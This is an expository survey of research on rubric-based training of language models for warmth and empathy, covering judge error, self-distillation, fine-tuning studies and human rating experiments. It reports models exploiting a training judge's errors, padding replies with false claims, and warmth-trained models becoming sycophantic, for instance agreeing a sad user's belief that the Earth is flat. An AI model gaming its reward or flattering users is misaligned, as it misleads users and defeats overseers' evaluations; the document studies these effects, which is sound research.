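Gunjal and colleagues' revised paper reports relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over models trained on a judge's direct rating, not over an untrained model. The larger improvement was on HealthBench, which used a language-model judge. An over-generous judge can't inflate the GPQA-Diamond score, but that result is noisy. In the first version of the paper, the best rubric method averaged 38.6% over four evaluations, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, against 34.1% for the direct-rating baseline.

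Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had a language model write questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for the final test. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on that test, but this figure doesn't show how much it improved. The test questions came from the same documents and the same question-writing model as the training questions, so the test criteria differed from the training criteria mainly in content. In an equivalent test of warmth, a model trained on replies to one set of bereaved users would pass if it scored well with another set.

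GPT-OSS-20B was the judge during Bhattarai and colleagues' training. If it also scored the held-out questions, any habits that exploited its errors would have transferred too, as they did with GPT-4o-mini. The paper does show that a rubric averages out some errors. When the errors on different criteria are independent and equally variable, a rubric reduces the noise as much as

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

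equally weighted criteria would. For the warmth rubric this is 100/26, or about 3.8, so the variance of the total is roughly a quarter of the variance of one mark. Averaging does nothing about an error that affects every criterion, such as a general readiness to give credit. More reassuringly, the trained model also improved on four reasoning benchmarks that didn't come from the documents, including mathematics problems with definite answers.

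*QUBRIC* is the strongest of these cases. The model's score rose by 5.9 points on moral reasoning and 8.9 on legal reasoning, both tested with a new subject and a judge from another company. It also rose by 4.3 points on narrative questions with an answer key. Each figure comes from a single run.

But the method depended on rewriting the training questions. Zhang and colleagues extracted key points from stronger models' answers and used them to turn each open question into a scenario with a fairly definite answer. For example, a vague question about safe testosterone levels became a case about an Olympic powerlifter's test results, with criteria such as ruling out natural causes. Rubric training on the original questions raised the moral and legal scores by only about 2.4 points each, and the narrative score by 0.2. On creative-writing prompts, which are closer to warmth, training on the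 rewritten questions raised the score from 51.6 to 58.9, while training on the original questions lowered it slightly, to 51.2.

It seems hard to do the same for the man who keeps reaching for the phone, because even if his message included more detail, a warm reply would not have key points the way a diagnosis does.

These successes are compatible with the declines Yang and colleagues found. In their runs, the reference score rose for a couple of hundred steps before it fell, so anyone who stopped training near the peak would have reported successful transfer.

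### Rewritten criteria

Yang and colleagues' second method, block dropout, is more relevant to the question of wording. A rubric may contain the same requirement several times in different words, and random dropout will usually leave at least one copy in place. If a requirement appears $r$ times and each copy drops out with probability $f$, the chance of losing every copy is only $f^r$, or one in eight with three copies and 50% dropout. Block dropout groups criteria with similar text and drops or keeps each group as a whole, which raises that chance to one in two.

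In one medical rubric, for example, the method put two criteria about the age at which a childhood elbow injury is most common in the same block, one giving ages 1 to 4 and the other ages 2 to 3. It also grouped an explanation of why older children rarely suffer the injury with a criterion that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". So a block can hold related requirements as well as paraphrases, and some criteria reward specific wording. A warmth rubric with an item like "says 'I'm sorry'" would teach the model a stock phrase however well it learned from the other items.

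Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points on the reference score in all six combinations of subject and model size. But in the one combination with two runs of each method, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair, 26.2% to 25.1%. The results hint that near-duplicate criteria allow a shortcut to persist, though they don't show what happens when training uses one wording instead of another.

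None of the rubric-training studies discussed so far retrains a model on paraphrased criteria and compares it with the original. The closest comparison is in the first version of Gunjal and colleagues' paper, where o3-mini and GPT-4o each wrote rubrics for the same questions with access to the same reference answers. The table gives HealthBench scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on each set of rubrics.

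| How the judge's marks became a reward | o3-mini's rubrics | GPT-4o's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.256 | 0.298 |
| One overall rating with the rubric in view | 0.311 | 0.319 |

Who wrote the rubric mattered more when the reward was a weighted sum. A judge that gives one overall rating may be less affected by how the criteria are worded. But the two rubrics probably differed in content as well as wording, and with only one score for each, the difference could be due to chance.

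Changing the content of the criteria can have a larger effect. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with several different rubrics, each time using an overall rating as the reward. Training with a fixed list of generic criteria gave a score of 0.290, while training with rubrics written for each prompt gave 0.372. Removing either the weights (0.376) or the criteria about pitfalls (0.384) from the prompt-specific rubrics made almost no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write poor pitfall criteria because it takes experience to anticipate how an answer will go wrong.

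The example warmth rubric is a fixed generic list, so its failure would be weak evidence that warmth can't be itemized. But the result for pitfalls gives little reason to hope that having a language model add a few penalties will fix a rubric.

*QUBRIC* includes an experiment that reworded the training questions rather than the criteria. Zhang and colleagues made the questions clearer without narrowing them. The model trained on the reworded questions scored 67.1 on hard prompts, compared with 68.6 after training on the original questions and 76.5 with the full method. This suggests that clearer phrasing didn't cause the full method's improvement.

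In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of criterion. A constitutive criterion contains everything the judge needs, such as "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion, such as "provides a scientifically accurate explanation", leaves the judge to work out what counts. They compared four judges with a reference judge using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Average agreement was 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for presupposing ones, but only 59 criteria were presupposing.

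The criterion "contains a word for an emotion" is constitutive, while "responds with tact" is presupposing. A designer who prefers constitutive criteria because they make judging more consistent will tend to write ones that stock phrases can satisfy. A rubric can supply what the judge needs to know about hydrogen bonding because somebody can state the fact in advance.

### When the model never sees the rubric

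Rubric training normally hides the rubric from the model. Bhattarai and colleagues also hide the passage each question is based on, which their judge can see. They compare the judge to an examiner with an answer key.

Removing the rubric is a more informative test for methods that do show it to the model during training. Bhattarai and colleagues cite one such method, rubric-scaffolded reinforcement learning, which uses checklists both to help the model write its practice replies and to supply the reward.

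Showing the model the rubric, instead of hiding it, greatly raises its score. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical rubrics rose from 33% to 78% when its prompt included the rubric for each question. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the reference panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its instructions included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, the model never reached that score, even after training.

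The models could already meet most of the criteria and only needed to know what they were. Rubrics in RubricHub's medical set average about 30 criteria, written separately for each question, and a model that can't see them has to guess them. The four warmth items are the same for every user, so a model could learn all four from the reward. After training, hiding the warmth rubric would therefore probably make much less difference than hiding a medical one.

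### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of a model's probabilities with and without the rubric gives a measure of training progress, which they call the self-internalization gap. They computed it from ten replies to each of 300 test prompts, all written with the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

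Here $o_{ij}$ is reply $j$ to prompt $i$, $N$ is the number of prompts, and $K$ is the number of replies to each. The two $\ell$ terms are the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), first with only the user's prompt and then with the rubric added.

Suppose a reply's average log-probability per token is −1.20 without the rubric and −1.05 with it. The gap is −1.20 − (−1.05) = −0.15. Since $e^{-0.15}$ is about 0.86, each token is on average 14% less probable without the rubric, and a whole reply of 100 tokens is about 3.3 million times less probable. If training raises the first figure to −1.08 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.03, which means the model now writes without the rubric almost as it would with it.

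Calculating the gap doesn't require a judge, yet the gap closely followed the reference panel's score, with a correlation over training of between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. Two curves that both rise and then flatten can easily have a high correlation, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. By contrast, the training score from the weak judge kept rising until the end of training, or very nearly, so it did not indicate when to stop.

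Mahmoud and colleagues checked two ways the measure might be misleading. The gap could close because the replies written with the rubric got worse, but in the weak-judge runs the panel's score for those replies stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. The gap could also close because replies were becoming longer and more repetitive, but length grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

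The measure can indicate judge error but not a bad rubric, because the panel's score and the replies used for comparison both depend on the same criteria. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the untrained model's replies when it couldn't see the rubric.

### A teacher that sees the rubric

Rezaei and colleagues use the same difference to train a model, in a method called rubric-guided self-distillation (RGSD). They make two copies of the starting model. The teacher copy never changes, and its prompt includes the rubric. The student copy gets only the user's prompt.

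The student writes a reply. At each token, the teacher reads the reply up to that point and produces its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "I'm so sorry for your loss. It" and gives "sounds" a probability of 0.3. The teacher's prompt contains the item "names the user's feeling", so it might give "sounds" 0.7, on the way to "It sounds like you're feeling deep grief". The student then becomes more likely to continue in that way. In symbols, training reduces

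$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $R$ the rubric, $y_{<t}$ the reply before token $t$, $T$ the length of the reply, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ the probabilities from student and teacher. $D$ is a capped version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

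Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD, which uses no judge during training, with GRPO, which they trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-5.4 scored the finished models. The table shows gains over the untrained versions, in percentage points, averaged across four models.

| Test | GRPO | RGSD |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out medical prompts from RubricHub | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| HealthBench | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Held-out science prompts from RubricHub | 2.9 | 3.5 |
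| ResearchQA | 6.1 | 6.3 |

Rezaei and colleagues regard RGSD and GRPO as equal in quality, which is fair because most results come from single runs. In medicine, RGSD did better on rubrics from the collection it had trained on and worse on the physicians' rubrics, so removing the judge from training didn't make the gains transfer better. With a stronger training judge, GRPO also scored higher on the science rubrics, 39.2% to 35.9%.

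The student recovered only part of what the teacher could do. On RubricHub, training without showing the student the rubric produced about 20% as much improvement in medicine as showing the rubric did, and about 11% as much in science. The rest of the improvement presumably depended on details of individual rubrics that the student could not predict.

RGSD did reduce some side effects. In an audit of the 7B medical models, a language model counted the factual claims in each reply and checked them. GRPO raised the number of claims from 15.8 to 38.4 per reply and the share of false ones from 30.5% to 45.1%. RGSD raised them less, to 25.8 claims and 35.1%. Some of the padding therefore seems to come from optimizing against a judge's score. But RGSD uses no judge, and its replies still gained false claims, perhaps because the rubric itself leads the teacher to say more.

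No known study has used RGSD for warmth. Doing so would help check the training judge, because the student can learn only how the teacher responds to the rubric. If a model trained this way on the four warmth items still wrote Reply A, judge error couldn't be the cause, and the rubric or the starting model's understanding of the items would be more likely causes. Rezaei and colleagues also tried showing the teacher a sample reply instead of the rubric. With the 7B model, this scored slightly lower on the medical rubrics (34.0% against 36.8%), but the same model had written the sample while seeing the rubric, and the rubric also determined the scores. Giving the teacher sincere letters of condolence and having naive raters judge the student would better test whether a model can learn warmth from examples when a rubric fails.

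## Warmth-trained models scored by measures they were not trained on

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. Then they fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. This method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate examples. It uses no reward, so there is no judge whose mistakes the model could learn to exploit.

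A list of warmth instructions guided the model that wrote the training examples, but the five trained models learned only from the examples. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reprint the instructions in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They include empathy specific to the user's situation, validation of feelings, reassurance, contractions and the word "we", and a warmth rubric could contain the same items.

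### A warmth score without criteria

Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate who is likely to have said something. The warm speakers are a friend, lover, mentor and idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator. With one speaker of each kind, the score for a reply $x$ is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid \text{"My friend said"})}{P(x \mid \text{"The stranger said"})}$$

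A reply scores log 2, or about 0.69, if GPT-2 assigns it twice as high a probability coming from the friend, and 0 if the probability is the same from both.

On 1,500 prompts that weren't in the training data, all five models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off. Ibrahim and colleagues used the models from the end of the second pass for the rest of the study.

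SocioT Warmth has no criteria, and the models weren't trained to raise it. But it isn't fully independent of the training, because the warmth instructions were to write "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend", and the score measures whether a reply sounds like something a friend would say.

Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer than the original models'. This may be the closest anyone has come to testing a warmth-trained model with naive raters. But the main article doesn't report the number of raters, the size of the difference or what the raters knew about the training. It also gives no win rate, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated.

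### How well automatic scores match people

Shi and colleagues compared SocioT Warmth and several other measures with human ratings of empathy. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each question, one empathetic and one colder, similar in length and practical content. GPT-4o-mini added a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the reply with the higher median counted as more empathetic. The table shows how often each measure ranked a pair of replies in the same order as people did.

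| Measure | Empathetic or colder, similar length | Empathetic or short neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 99% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Classifier trained by Shi and colleagues | 61% | 91% | 76% |

SocioT Warmth has a low average mainly because it usually gave the short neutral reply the higher score. It seems to score short texts higher in general. In a set of handwritten examples, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while two sentences of sympathy scored 0.091. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned models' replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, so length might explain part of their rise in warmth. It probably doesn't explain much, because that difference is far smaller than the one between a full reply and a single sentence.

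The score also measures something other than empathy. A friend might well say "Just OK.", and it could sound friendly without being empathetic.

When the replies were of similar length, SocioT Warmth was only 6 points behind GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, so random guessing could score below 50% on these pairs, and SocioT Warmth may be better than chance. The paper doesn't specify whether the ties were in the human ratings or in the automatic scores. If they were in the automatic scores, the rule put GPT-4o and Gemini at a disadvantage, because they score in whole numbers and so must often give both replies the same score.

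The human ratings are noisy too. Shi and colleagues found that people used very different standards when scoring the same text, yet no participant rated both replies in a pair. If strict raters scored one reply and lenient raters scored the other, the ranking of the two could be reversed.

The similar-length pairs are more relevant to box-ticking, because Shi and colleagues had toned down stock apologies and reassurances in them. The language-model judges agreed with people almost perfectly when the contrast was obvious, but only about 60% of the time when it was subtle and the replies had fewer stock phrases. Length also changed, so the comparison can't show that the judges depend on those phrases.

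### Judges that people validated on other replies

Shi and colleagues then scored their own fine-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, each with about 8 billion parameters. They compared each original model with a version trained to be warm everywhere and an "adaptive" version. The adaptive version was trained to be direct on factual questions, firm about mistaken claims, professional on medical and safety questions, and warm about personal troubles.

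Six evaluators scored the replies, and the warm version came first in 17 of the 18 comparisons. GPT-4o's average score for Llama's replies rose from 3.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Other gains were tiny, such as Qwen3's rise from 0.861 to 0.867 on one of the trained evaluators.

The 18 comparisons are not fully independent, because four of the evaluators have the same underlying design and training data, and the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini, used the same prompt. That prompt reserves its top mark for replies that are "highly compassionate, validating, nuanced, and emotionally precise". This wording works as a short rubric, and "validating" is also in the warmth instructions.

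More importantly, nobody asked people to rate these models. The human ratings covered only the replies that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had written to test the evaluators. How much they reveal about the trained models depends on how closely a judge agrees with people on the trained models' replies. Suppose that the judge agrees with people with probability $a$ on every pair, and prefers the trained model's reply on a share $w$ of prompts. People would then prefer it on a share

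$$wa + (1-w)(1-a)$$

and the transfer ratio from judge to people would be $2a - 1$. If the judge prefers the trained model 70% of the time and agrees with people 60% of the time, people would prefer it only 54% of the time, for a ratio of 0.2. With 99% agreement the ratio would be 0.98.

The true figure for warmth training could be anywhere in this range. The 60% is probably too low, because of the ties and the noisy ratings. But the formula assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the training. If judges give too much credit for validation and the training teaches models to validate, people might like the trained models less than the formula predicts.

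### Warmth without the instructions

Shi and colleagues' results also allow a rough version of the test in which the rubric is removed. Shi and colleagues prompted the untrained Llama model with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions, and separately trained the same model on replies that followed those instructions. GPT-4o scored the replies from both for empathy on CounselBench, a set of 100 mental-health questions.

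| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Empathy mark, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for plain answers | 3.47 |
| Untrained, with the warmth instructions in its prompt | 4.67 |
| Trained on warm versions of 15,870 shared conversations | 4.28 |
| Trained on 4,803 warm replies to questions from specific fields | 3.61 |

After training on the shared conversations, Llama showed about two-thirds of the improvement that the instructions had given it, without having them in its prompt. In Rezaei and colleagues' medical experiments, where every question had its own rubric, the equivalent share was about 20%. A fixed list seems easier to learn than rubrics that change with each question, though a model may learn it only as a formula.

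Training on the other dataset improved Llama's score by only an eighth as much, and training on its warm replies lowered Qwen3's score from 3.95 to 3.56. This may be partly because only a sixth of the dataset's examples came from emotional support. Shi and colleagues caution that CounselBench covers a narrow subject and that its creators found language-model judges can overrate replies.

### The rise in errors

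Ibrahim and colleagues' main finding was that warmth training made their models less accurate. Error rates rose by 4.9 points on quiz questions (TriviaQA), 8.4 points on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 points on conspiracy theories and other disinformation (a set they call Disinfo), and 8.6 points on medical questions (MedQA). In a regression that controls for the model and the test, the average increase was 7.43 points.

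The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, includes a warm model's answer on whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The answer called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief" instead of calling the idea a hoax.

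These errors matter for judging warmth as well as for safety. In one of the study's illustrations, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and a warm model consoles him and agrees that it is. A rater asked only which reply is warmer might choose this one partly because it agrees. Some of a model's gain in rated warmth could therefore be a gain in agreeableness, which is the kind of confusion Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity is meant to detect.

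The instructions for rewriting the replies explicitly asked GPT-4o to preserve factual accuracy, but that was not enough to prevent the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a set of mathematics problems, except for an 8.6-point drop for Llama-8b on MMLU, so they had not become less capable across the board. Adjusting for reply length still left an increase of 6.99 points, so shorter replies do not explain it either.

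To check whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates as warmth training did, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the replies in a "cold" style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

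Prompting the original models with the warmth instructions also raised errors, but less than fine-tuning did and less consistently. The largest increases, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, occurred when the user had stated a wrong belief.

### Is warmth to blame?

Shi and colleagues think that fine-tuning on this kind of data causes much of the damage, whatever the tone of the replies. They prepared a larger set of conversations from the same source and trained each model on two versions of it, one with the original replies and one with warm rewrites. The table shows the change in score, in points, from the model before fine-tuning. MASK, the source of Ibrahim and colleagues' disinformation questions, tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

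| Test | Llama, original | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, original | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The warm version scored lower than the version with the original replies in four of these 12 pairs, higher in seven and the same in one. This would be a serious objection if Ibrahim and colleagues had compared their warm models only with untrained ones.

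The cold models were also trained on shared conversations, but on the whole they didn't become less accurate, which suggests that this training isn't enough to cause the errors. Shi and colleagues don't discuss this result, although the preprint they were responding to, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), had already reported it for two models. The published article added GPT-4o, whose cold version was trained at a lower learning rate than its warm one, so that comparison is less exact.

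Neither control isolates the effect of warmth. One of Shi and colleagues' two sets of replies is in ChatGPT's own words and the other is rewritten, so the sets differ in more than tone. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting both sets, but their control replies were cold rather than neutral. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy and a terse, direct style raises it, the two effects could cancel out and make fine-tuning look harmless. A neutral rewrite by the same model would be a better control than either.

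The two teams also trained and tested their models differently. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, for one pass instead of two, at twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. They asked the TruthfulQA and MedQA questions as multiple choice. Ibrahim and colleagues had their models answer those questions freely, and found little harm on MMLU, which is multiple choice. Llama-8b was the only model in both studies, and it had no cold version. Almost any fine-tuning of this kind may harm small models, and warmth may be a problem for larger ones too.

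Shi and colleagues' smaller dataset provides some evidence against the claim in their paper's title. In that dataset, GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the adaptive replies to the same questions.

| MASK honesty score | Untrained | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Training the three models to be warm everywhere made them all less honest under pressure, and each did worse than its adaptive counterpart. The adaptive data included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which might have taught honesty directly. The warm models lost at most 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. So warmth may make a model less likely to contradict someone while doing little harm to its factual knowledge.

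### Empathy as a reward

Shi and colleagues ran one additional experiment that, unlike the fine-tuning described so far, used a rubric as a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a published method called PERM. For each of 3,000 prompts, the model wrote an analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. A judge, GLM-4-9B, scored the analysis for understanding and the reply for how well it expressed empathy and met the user's unspoken needs.

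The reward combines the three scores through their harmonic mean, with smaller terms for length and general quality. With scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.25}} = 0.5$$

A model therefore can't easily make up for a misunderstanding with kind phrases, as it could under the weighted sum in the example rubric.

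Shi and colleagues trained one model for warmth, in a single run. Its empathy score on CounselBench, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 3.59 to 3.92. The questions, the judge and the wording of the criteria all differed from those used in training, so some of the gain transferred. The model's scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. Shi and colleagues don't report the gain under the training reward, so the share that transferred is unknown.

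The prompt for this evaluation told the model not to add emotional language or supportive commentary. The trained model's higher score could mean that its warmth was robust enough to survive this instruction, or that it had learned to express warmth whether or not anyone wanted it.

Kardia-R1, Yuan and colleagues' system, has the strongest claim to human evidence for rubric-trained empathy. On 160 test cases, the three psychology experts generally preferred its replies to those of GPT-4o and PsyLLM, a model built for counselling. But the experts judged the replies by the training criteria, so this wasn't an independent test. Under their instructions, they rated empathy by how well a reply "recognized, mirrored, and validated" the user's emotional state, which nearly describes Reply A. If the experts couldn't settle a disagreement by discussion, a language model decided.

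The comparison also can't show what the rubric reward contributed. Before that stage, the models had learned to imitate supportive conversations written by GPT-4o. These are the empathy scores that GPT-5-mini gave at each stage:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.64 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.59 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.30 | 3.65 | 3.68 |
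| Gemma-7B | 2.41 | 3.68 | 3.75 |

The rubric reward accounts for 2% to 6% of the total improvement. The experts never compared the finished models with the imitation-only versions, so their preference may have had little to do with the reward. The imitation stage also used a rubric to help filter and revise the conversations.

### How close each study comes to the three tests

| Study | Rewording | Withholding the list from the model | Independent judging |
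|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, fine-tuning | Not tested | Partly: the list shaped the examples, but the article doesn't compare warmth with and without it in the prompt | SocioT Warmth and human raters, with few details about the raters |
| Shi and colleagues, fine-tuning | Not tested | Roughly, through the CounselBench marks | Language models and trained evaluators, but no people |
| Shi and colleagues, empathy reward | Partly: the wording changed along with the questions and the judge | Not tested separately | GPT-4o, but no people |
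| Yuan and colleagues, rubric reward | Not tested | Not tested | A new language model and three experts, all using the training criteria |

The rewording test would need fairly few resources using Ibrahim and colleagues' design. GPT-4o could rewrite the same 1,617 conversations from paraphrased instructions, and a second group of models could train on the results. Ibrahim and colleagues have published code and data, as have Shi and colleagues, so another team could start from these and have naive raters compare the two groups of models with the originals.

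## What untrained human raters can detect

Asking untrained raters to compare warmth-trained models with the originals assumes that people can tell warmth from a learned formula. These raters don't know the rubric's criteria, so they can't reward a reply just for meeting them. But they may still like the stock phrases that the training judge scores highly, and experiments on machine-written empathy give some reason to think they do.

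### Blind ratings of machine empathy

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. The researchers prepared ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies to each from GPT-4 and people. Participants read one reply from each source, rated both for compassion from 1 to 5, and chose the one that addressed the account better.

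In the first experiment, 54 participants rated replies without knowing who or what had written them. They gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 and the human replies 3.50. The effect size (d), which is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across participants, was 0.73. If these gaps follow a normal distribution, about three-quarters of participants rated GPT-4's replies higher.

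A panel of students and research assistants ranked ten volunteers, and the top five wrote the human replies. In the third and fourth experiments, trained volunteers from a crisis helpline wrote them instead. In the second and third experiments, some participants were told which reply came from AI.

| Human writers | Source of replies | Participants | GPT-4's lead in compassion (points) | GPT-4's reply chosen |
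|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected volunteers | Hidden | 98 | 0.65 | 68% |
| Selected volunteers | Shown | 99 | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis responders | Hidden | 126 | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis responders | Shown | 121 | 0.38 | 62% |

In another comparison, raters scored the selected volunteers no lower than the crisis responders and preferred neither group. Helpline training may do little for a short written message, or it may improve something untrained readers don't notice.

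Gueorguieva and colleagues found a similar lead for AI. Their raters gave three models average scores of 4.14 to 4.20, and human writers with a background in psychology 3.71. They cite a review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled difference of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

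The rating scales may favour the usual AI template. In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how "responsive" each reply was, partly by whether it paraphrased the person's experience and validated their feelings. Most model replies open with these two tactics. GPT-4 scored higher on this scale too, but using it is close to applying a warmth rubric. The compassion score is better evidence that people didn't find GPT-4's replies canned, because one of its three items was whether the reply was impersonal.

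All of these raters compared models with people, whereas a test of rubric training compares two versions of one model. If models already please readers this much without rubric training, the training has less room to show an improvement.

### The effect of a label

People give the same words lower ratings when they believe a machine wrote them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) describes nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, labelled as written by a person or by AI. They rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. The difference held across several models, reply lengths and delays, and came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a reply labelled as human also rated it lower.

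This suspicion could distort a warmth test. If formulaic wording makes raters suspect that a chatbot wrote a reply, they may mark it down for its presumed author as well as its content. A tester can avoid this by telling all raters that AI wrote both replies, which real users would also know.

People can rate a reply highly without wanting it. In the studies behind *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants choosing between a human and ChatGPT picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website.

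### High ratings for flattery

Untrained raters can also reward a reply for taking the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from an online forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticized what the person had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or critical model over eight turns.

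The table shows the effect of flattery compared with criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality (points on a 7-point scale) | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +25% | −10% |

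Participants also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. No participant compared the two kinds of reply, so their "preference" is a difference between the average ratings of two groups. The advice in the imagined disputes was bad by the standards of the forum's readers, but nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been in the right.

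The first experiment is especially relevant to warmth because it varied style separately from agreement. Some replies were informal and emotional, while others were neutral and machine-like. Agreement raised the quality ratings. The warmer style had no statistically significant effect on them, though a small effect could still exist. Asking untrained raters which reply is better may therefore mostly measure which one agrees with the user.

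Asking "Which reply is warmer?" is more direct but may not solve the problem, because agreement can seem warm, as it might in Ibrahim and colleagues' flat-Earth example. Asking whether a reply was flattering wouldn't help much, because participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

### One reply and twenty

Box-ticking is hard to see in a single reply. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, human writers used an average of 5.49 different tactics per reply and the three models averaged between 5.13 and 5.50, so individual model replies were about as varied as human ones. But the models kept using the same tactics in much the same order. The longest reported template matched 83–90% of the model replies and covered 81–92% of the text in those replies.

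A shorter version of the template, which describes how replies begin, shows why repetition matters. It matched 88% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies and 61% of the human ones. A reader who knew these figures and saw one matching reply would have little to go on, since

$$\frac{0.88}{0.61} \approx 1.4$$

so the match is only 1.4 times as likely if GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reply. If twenty replies from the same source all matched, the ratio would be $(0.88/0.61)^{20}$, or about 1,500. This treats the replies as independent and assumes that the reader notices the pattern. The human replies also came from several writers, and one person replying twenty times would probably repeat herself more than a group does.

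In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' first three experiments, each participant read ten AI replies and, on the whole, still preferred them. But those replies addressed ten different situations, half of them happy, and each appeared with a human reply. The researchers also averaged each person's ratings, so the results would not show a decline between the first reply and the tenth.

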